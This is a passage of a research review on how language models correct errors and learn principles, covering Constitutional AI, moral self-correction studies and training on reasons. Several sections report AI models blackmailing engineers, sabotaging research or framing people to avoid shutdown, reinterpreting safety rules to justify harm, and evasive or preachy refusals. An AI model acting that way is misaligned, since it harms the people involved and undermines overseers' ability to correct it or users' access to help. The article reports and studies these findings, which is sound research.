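| Qwen2.5 72B, arithmetic | 16.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40.0% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |

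At least one label produced a significant increase in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Repetition alone doesn't explain this. When Chen and colleagues put the second copy of the claim in Qwen2.5's own reasoning, the model identified the error in 23.3% of cases, compared with 70.0% when the copy was in a memory note. The wording of the label also mattered. With a nonsense word in place of "memory", the rate was 30.0%, no better than with the claim in plain brackets.

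But the new labels hardly changed the final answers. Qwen2.5 reached the right answer in 76.7% of cases when the claim appeared only in its own reasoning and in 80.0% when a memory note repeated it. Llama 3.3's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 70.0% to 56.7%, but with 30 problems a difference that size could be due to chance. The models had often recalculated the result without mentioning the mistake. Relabelling therefore restored explicit correction, which matters to anyone who reads or logs the reasoning, but the models were already using their ability to reach the right answer.

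In these tests, every planted claim was false, so a model that objected to everything in a memory note would have done just as well. The habit of checking such notes is also easy to override. In a separate test, Qwen2.5 adopted a false claim from a memory note 3.3% of the time, but 70.0% of the time when given a one-sentence instruction to treat the note as true and not verify it.

### What the first training has to supply

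If later training brings out an ability, the model must have acquired it earlier. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from Essential AI, tested for the ability to correct errors in 40 versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its initial training. The researchers gave each version flawed solutions to problems from six sets of tasks, followed by "Wait". The models corrected at least one planted error in 231 of the 240 combinations of version and task set, and at least one of their own errors in 154.

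A single success is an easy standard to meet, but accuracy on the planted errors rose fairly steadily with more training. It rose less regularly on the models' own errors, where the models pointed out mistakes more and more often but this did not lead as reliably to right answers. The test again contained only wrong solutions, so a growing habit of announcing mistakes would look the same as a growing ability to find them.

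The strongest evidence that training can add the ability to correct comes from models whose first training contained no corrections. In *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024), researchers trained models from scratch on computer-generated school mathematics problems. Some models were trained only on correct solutions. Others were trained on solutions with wrong steps inserted, each followed by a marker cancelling the step and then by a correct one. On the hardest problems in one test, the model trained on error-free solutions was 78% accurate, while the model trained with a 50% chance of inserting a wrong step was 94% accurate, although both had trained on the same amount of text.

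The models trained on error-free solutions could already detect mistakes to some extent. After a very small adjustment, a detector that read their internal activity could classify whether a step was possible at that point with 99% accuracy, though it caught only about 60% of the models' mistakes. Restarting a step whenever the detector flagged it raised accuracy by only about two points on the hardest problems. Ye and colleagues then fine-tuned these models on mistakes and repairs using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. This did not improve accuracy significantly. Fine-tuning all the weights did, but it took about as much training as starting again.

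Tsui also used LoRA, and 5,306 examples were enough to make a large difference. The most likely reason is that Llama's earlier training data included a great deal of web text in which people correct one another, while the earlier training data for Ye and colleagues' models contained no corrections. Light training seems able to redirect an ability a model already has, but not create a new one.

Reinforcement learning seems to have a similar limit. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied it to models that reasoned poorly in Korean, then gave them mathematics problems with their earlier wrong solutions. The training did not produce self-correction in Korean, and it did not improve their Korean reasoning much.

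### Learning the form of revision first

A model that seldom checks its work may need only examples of checking to benefit more from reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied this with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5 3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama 3.2 3B about 30%. Before this training, Qwen checked results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama did.

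Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on worked attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed checking, backtracking and two kinds of planning. After reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen. During that training, it checked and backtracked more but planned less. Llama did equally well when every fine-tuning example ended in a wrong answer. It stayed at about 30% to 35% when the examples contained empty reasoning or meaningless filler of the same length, so extra text alone did not help.

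These results suggest that a model can learn to go through the steps of revision before it learns to revise effectively. The examples get the model to stop and compare a result with the target, and the reward then strengthens the checks that lead to solutions. Neither account fully fits, because the examples gave Llama a habit it had mostly lacked, but one that relied on arithmetic it could presumably already do.

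An attempt that never reaches the target can still contain correct checks, such as rejecting 8 × 35 = 280 as too high. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training on mistaken checks works as well as training on correct ones. The benefit also appeared only after reinforcement learning with a reward that distinguished solved puzzles from unsolved ones. McKenzie and colleagues found that fine-tuning alone made restarts more frequent but didn't improve them.

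Countdown is a narrow test, so Gandhi and colleagues also continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web text that another model had rewritten as worked answers. When 8.3 million tokens of this text included frequent checking and similar behaviours, Llama again matched Qwen on Countdown after reinforcement learning. It improved much less when the same amount of text included few of these behaviours.

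### Knowing how to check and knowing when

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to distinguish between the two accounts by rebuilding trained reasoning models from their untrained versions. In each hybrid, the untrained model wrote the text. Wherever the trained model would have chosen a different token, the hybrid altered the untrained model's internal activity to encourage a kind of reasoning, such as checking a result, chosen based on the trained model's internal activity.

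The hybrids recovered about 76% of the gain in mathematics accuracy for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but only about 11% for four models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while imitation adds new ones. This agrees with Tsui's comparison, where one of the same imitation-trained models, a version of Llama, also got better at fixing the user's errors. But the low figure for imitation could also mean that the method failed to reproduce what those models had learned. The gains also cover mathematical reasoning in general, not only correction.

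Even the 76% doesn't mean that the untrained models were already disposed to reconsider, because the hybrid relied on the trained model to decide when to check. Knowing when to check is a large part of being disposed to reconsider, since a model that can check a step but doesn't do so at the right moment will leave the error in place.

Reasoning models have this problem too. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Most of the models could tell, when asked, that a passage of reasoning dealt with an unrelated question. But when the researchers inserted the same passage into the models' own reasoning, the models tended to continue it, and their accuracy dropped sharply. The larger models recovered less well than the smaller ones from short irrelevant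 passages.

Tsui found almost no blind spot in the 70-billion-parameter model from this family, but Tsui planted particular errors in answers to the right question, while Yang and colleagues planted reasoning that could lead the model away from the question altogether. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably when the planted reasoning contained a wrong solution, or a complete solution to a slightly different question, but it did little for the other kinds of planted reasoning. Even where it helped most, the models remained far less accurate than when they solved the problem from scratch.

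## Revision towards stated principles

An arithmetic problem has a right answer, so a tester can count how often a model corrects its mistakes and how often it changes correct answers to wrong ones. Because there is no answer key for replying to someone who asks how to shoplift, developers write principles, such as a rule against helping with crimes, and a person or another model judges which of two replies fits them better. The judge sees only the text, so a model can score well either by adopting the principle or by learning the wording judges prefer. The difference appears in situations the training didn't cover, where a model that has internalised the principle should still act on it, while having learned the preferred wording doesn't help.

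### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) starts from a model that was trained only to be helpful and would assist with almost anything. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then receives a prewritten instruction to identify ways its reply was harmful, unethical or illegal. It writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. It then receives a second instruction to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and the new reply advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble.

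Each pair of instructions expressed a principle that the researchers drew at random from a set of 16. They ran four rounds of critique and revision for each of 182,831 prompts, about three quarters of them written by a model. They then fine-tuned a model that had only been pretrained on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful replies.

The training text therefore left out the harmful first reply, the critique and the principle, so the model got no practice in revising. It could learn why hacking is wrong only from whatever explanation the revised replies gave. In a second stage, a model chose the better of two replies according to a randomly selected principle, and a reward model learned from these choices. Reinforcement learning then used the reward model's scores as the reward.

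Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision directly, without a critique. They scored both kinds of revision with a reward model based on human judgements of harm. Critiques clearly helped small models but made almost no difference for large ones. The researchers also read samples from a 52-billion-parameter model and found that its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, although its revisions were usually less harmful than the original responses. The instruction to remove harmful content was apparently enough for a large model, whether or not it had described the fault correctly.

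A published sequence about shoplifting shows that critiques and revisions could be only loosely connected. The first revision replaced tips on theft with a suggestion to try food banks. In its second critique, the model called this reply perfect, but the procedure required a rewrite anyway, so the model changed a few words. In its fourth critique, the model objected that talk of the law might be too intense for young children, though nothing in the request suggested a child, and the revision that followed dropped the point that theft is illegal. Across many prompts, harmlessness scores rose with each revision while helpfulness scores fell.

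### Replies that sound principled

An earlier Anthropic assistant, trained on human comparisons, was often evasive. When someone asked how to get rid of homeless people, it apologised and refused to respond. Anthropic had asked its crowdworkers to choose the less harmful reply, and few replies are less harmful than a refusal to engage. Bai and colleagues designed Constitutional AI partly to fix this, and their model was almost never evasive.

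After too much reinforcement learning, however, the model became overly harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or added stock phrases of comfort. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, it rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The rejection follows from a principle against racism, but the reassurance has little to do with the question and seems to be wording that scored well elsewhere.

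The researchers improved the style mainly by changing which replies scored well. They rewrote some principles so that the judge model would avoid choosing replies that were "too preachy" or condescending, and they used all 16 principles instead of one throughout. When the judge reasoned before choosing, they also limited the probabilities it assigned to between 40% and 60%, because near-certain judgments led the trained model to give extreme replies. They judged the improvement by reading samples, so its size is unknown.

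### Following a moral instruction

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could apply a principle just because the prompt named it. The instruction came with the question, so the model had no earlier answer to revise. One test described a grandfather and grandson trying to book a cab and asked which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The description doesn't include this information, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. The researchers asked their largest model, with 175 billion parameters, to avoid stereotypes and to think about how to do so. This reduced its bias score by 84%. The ability appeared in models with about 22 billion parameters or more.

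In another test, models filled in pronouns for people in various occupations. Depending on the instruction, a large model could choose pronouns that were unrelated to the real share of women in each job or that matched it almost perfectly. This is evidence that the model could apply different ideas of fairness on request, but not that it held any of them.

The third test concerned admission to a law school course. With no instruction about race, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to favour admitting a Black student than an otherwise identical white student. When it was told not to rely on race and reasoned before answering, it was 7 points more likely to favour admitting the Black student. Ganguli and colleagues note that favouring a disadvantaged group may sometimes be desirable, but a model that followed the instruction exactly would have treated the two students alike.

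In *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) repeated such instructions over several rounds to Mistral 7B, which had no safety training, and examined the model's internals for signs of change. On multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, all the improvement came from the first instruction. When the model wrote text, its toxicity score kept falling in later rounds.

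To measure the change inside the model, the researchers compared its internal activity with a pattern for biased or toxic text, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better. In the text-writing task, the later layers scored about 1.03 at worst and 0.98 at best. In another test, when the instruction included the right answer, the model answered every question correctly, but its internal activity still resembled biased statements. The researchers concluded that the instructions give the model a shortcut to acceptable answers without removing the immoral content it has stored, and called this kind of self-correction superficial.

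The internal measurements are weaker evidence than they seem. A model has to represent a stereotype to reject it, so we should expect some resemblance to a biased statement. If the measure hardly changes when every answer becomes correct, it may reflect the subject of the question more than the model's decision.

Liu and colleagues examined 300 prompts and found that in 87% of them the model tended to keep the offensive phrase and add milder text after it. One passage reported that a footballer had been suspended for calling her opponents "a bunch of cowards". In the second round, the model repeated the insult and added that many people had found it toxic and that the player had apologised. Such additions can improve the score for the whole passage even though the phrase remains. In this case, though, the insult is part of a news report, and deleting it would remove the reason for the suspension.

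A follow-up, *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024), concludes that models are not morally sensitive and use outside feedback on moral questions poorly. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that self-correction is superficial and tries to explain why it still works. This work all concerns the effects of instructions, and Liu and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning might do more.

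### Training on reasons

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used this problem to compare kinds of training data. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate of misconduct.

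| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with the right conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with the right conduct and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite | | 19% |

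In the second and third rows, every example showed the assistant declining to act unethically, in scenarios much like those in the test. To get replies with more reasoning, the researchers added instructions to the prompt, including some about honesty and respect for rules, and deleted them before training. The assistant behaved equally well in both sets, but in the second it spent more effort on its ethical obligations. A check with equal numbers of transcripts gave similar results, so the difference doesn't come from having more examples.

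In the advice data, a user faced the dilemma and the assistant only had to discuss it, with no tools and no threat of being shut down. Although this was much less like the test, 3 million tokens of it worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test.

The last row involves revision. Claude first drafted its advice under an instruction to follow its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the character and values it wants Claude to have. It then reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit that section better. Training on the unrevised drafts left misconduct at 19%, close to where it started. As in the 2022 method, the model trained only on the final reply, but here the result depended almost entirely on the quality of the revision.

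These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasons, because replies written under extra instructions, or rewritten with the constitution in view, may also be more careful, more deferential or clearer. A stricter test would keep the advice in the rewritten replies the same but remove the explanations or replace them with bad ones.

The researchers also ran a broad automated audit to see how the models behaved in other situations. Training on scenarios like those in the test reduced misconduct in the test but not in the audit. The model trained on advice scored best overall on misconduct in the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training a model to conform in scenarios close to a test can therefore hide a problem that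 remains in other situations.

Kutasov and colleagues also taught reasons by training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that act well. This training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail, and the benefit survived later reinforcement learning. The researchers worried that a model might memorise the constitution without acting on it, but models that recalled it better also tended to blackmail less. However, the models gave different answers about Claude's beliefs and about "your" beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when a scenario gave the AI another name, so the principles seem to be tied partly to a character called Claude.

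### The same replies, different principles

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show most clearly that training a model on replies that conform to a principle can leave open which principle it learns. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, either by a belief that things should be affordable or by a liking for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations expressing those preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

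The same method, applied to misconduct by agents, used documents that explained why a model should not put its own survival or goals first. The test again involved an agent that learned it might be replaced.

| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations that include the model's reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Explanatory documents, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

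The advantage shrank with enough data. Qwen3 also came close to zero without the documents when it trained on many more conversations that included reasoning. Both approaches supplied reasons, so this result narrows the gap between two ways of teaching reasons but provides little evidence about training on conforming replies alone.

Li and colleagues also compared three versions of the documents, all with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another added the values behind them, and a third added many more detailed rules until it was as long as the second. Both additions reduced misconduct, but explaining the values worked better against one failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this failure fell from 20% with only the five rules to 12% with more rules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3, it fell from 6% to 2% and 0%,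 respectively.

### When a few examples disagree

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how well principles learned from documents persist through later training. Their models chose which ship to send on a trading run. The team first trained some models on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. The team then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit led to the same choice.

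In new cases where the charter and profit favoured different choices, the version of GLM-4.5-Air trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the version trained on text about profit took the profitable option 92% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 decisions (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Charter-following fell to 13%, and profit-seeking fell to 46%.

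This is understandable because the 164 decisions were the only ones in the fine-tuning that distinguished between the two motives, and all of them supported the same one. The other 8,028 were compatible with either. But real training data is likely to contain some examples that conflict with a developer's principles, and a few could have a large effect.

The model that now chose profit still discussed and endorsed the charter in conversation about as readily as before, so an evaluation based on conversation would have missed the change. In another experiment, a related model that reasoned before choosing sometimes quoted the charter and then took the profitable option. These models had learned the wording of the principles and could apply them, but the principles no longer determined what they did.

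Fine-tuning covered five of the charter's seven rules, and Baines and colleagues also tested the two that the models had only read about. Reading about the charter raised compliance with these two rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone following them.

The experiment used an invented trading charter, and the paper acknowledges that its methods may differ from those of the leading laboratories. A model might also hold more firmly to principles that agree with the moral views in its initial training. The results are compatible with Anthropic's, because Anthropic's later reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour and so supported the principles. Together, the results suggest that teaching principles first works well when later examples agree with them but can fail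 when even a few do not.

### Training the act of revising

All of these models were trained on finished replies or documents. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to critique and revise their own drafts, using principles supplied in the prompt. The model writes a draft, checks it against the principles, decides whether to keep or revise it, and writes a final reply. Each training prompt included a random selection from 125 principles, so the model could not succeed by memorising one fixed set.

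The models first imitated examples written mostly by GPT-4.1, and a third of these examples left the draft unchanged. Reinforcement learning then rewarded revisions that a judge preferred to the draft. The judge also compared each draft with the untrained model's reply, which removed the incentive to write a poor draft and then improve it.

On 16 principles not seen in training, a judge preferred the trained models' replies to those of the untrained models in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons. A fairer comparison is with untrained models prompted to follow the same steps. The trained models also won most of these comparisons, but they revised more than 90% of their drafts, while the prompted models revised between 21% and 99%. The last column therefore counts only cases in which both models revised their drafts.

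| Model | Trained model preferred, all cases | Trained model preferred, both revised |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 66.8% | 55.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.5% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 82.2% | 64.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.0% | 76.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 86.9% | 82.9% |

For Mistral and Tülu, training evidently improved the revisions themselves. For the two Olmo models, much of the advantage came from revising more often, and the rest could be due to chance. The test prompts were chosen to provoke violations, so most drafts may have needed revision. Testing the trained models on drafts that already satisfied the principles would show whether they can leave a good reply unchanged.

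Bell and colleagues also trained a copy of Olmo 3 7B with Constitutional AI and gave it the new principles in its prompt. The judge preferred the model trained to revise over this copy in 77.1% of comparisons on new general principles, 72.4% on medical ones and 59.0% on financial ones. This is good evidence that practice in revising carries over to principles absent from training, and does so better than training on revised replies alone.

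The judge was another language model, but human majorities shared its overall preference. They chose the trained models in 85.3% of a smaller set of comparisons, compared with 91.3% for the judge. The trained models' final replies were about twice as long as those of the prompted models, but length doesn't seem to explain the result, because the trained models kept their advantage in cases where their replies were shorter.

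These models learned to apply whatever principles they receive, within limits that came from earlier training. When the researchers supplied harmful principles, the models complied in less than 1% of cases, as did models without the revision training. The ability to revise towards a principle is thus separate from a commitment to it, and a developer who wants both may have to train for both.

### What laboratories say they do

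Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic has used their techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. The company combines documents about the constitution, conversations that show principled answers to difficult questions, and varied reinforcement learning. The researchers say demonstrations of good behaviour are often not enough on their own, and found that demonstrations together with the principles behind them worked best.

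OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Its Model Spec is a public description of how its models should behave, and in October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The company is exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version, according to a Reuters report carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

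According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the updated Model Spec keeps firm safety boundaries and a chain of command that determines which instructions apply when they conflict, but drops much of the detailed guidance on style.

### Whether the reasons matter

One reason to care only about consistent behaviour is that a model's conduct is what helps or harms people. Developers can also test conduct much more directly than motives. A model's stated reasons are poor evidence of what it will do, since the ship dispatchers praised the charter but chose profit. Moral reasoning does not guarantee good conduct either. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model described blackmail as an ethical grey area, then went ahead with it because being shut down would prevent it from pursuing its goal.

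Rules also have practical advantages. People can predict what a rule requires and notice when a model breaks it, whereas a broad value such as care leaves much more room for interpretation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for a clear public framework as AI becomes more capable and widely used, and explicit rules make it easier for outsiders to check whether a model follows such a framework. More detailed rules also reduced misconduct in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

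The argument for stating reasons begins with the fact that no set of examples covers every situation. A conforming reply usually fits several principles, and those principles can require different things in other situations. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) makes the same point about human comparisons: a person may choose one reply over another for several unrelated or conflicting reasons. The preference for cream cheese was consistent with both thrift and patriotism, so the conversations about cheese could not determine which car the model would recommend.

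Much of the disagreement depends on which situations "consistent" covers. If two models behaved identically in every possible situation, the reasons behind their behaviour would make no practical difference to users. But developers can test only a small sample of situations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in the scenarios it had trained on and worse elsewhere. Consistent behaviour in unforeseen situations therefore depends on what a model generalises from its examples. The experiments so far support teaching reasons to achieve this, though they also show that explanations can't make up for examples that contradict them.

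The choice of examples matters for the same reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have overdetermined answers, meaning that several considerations favour the same reply, so a model or a reader can't learn from them what to do in a hard case. The dispatchers' 8,028 ambiguous decisions had the same weakness. A developer can avoid it by including cases in which the intended principle and its most likely substitute call for different replies.
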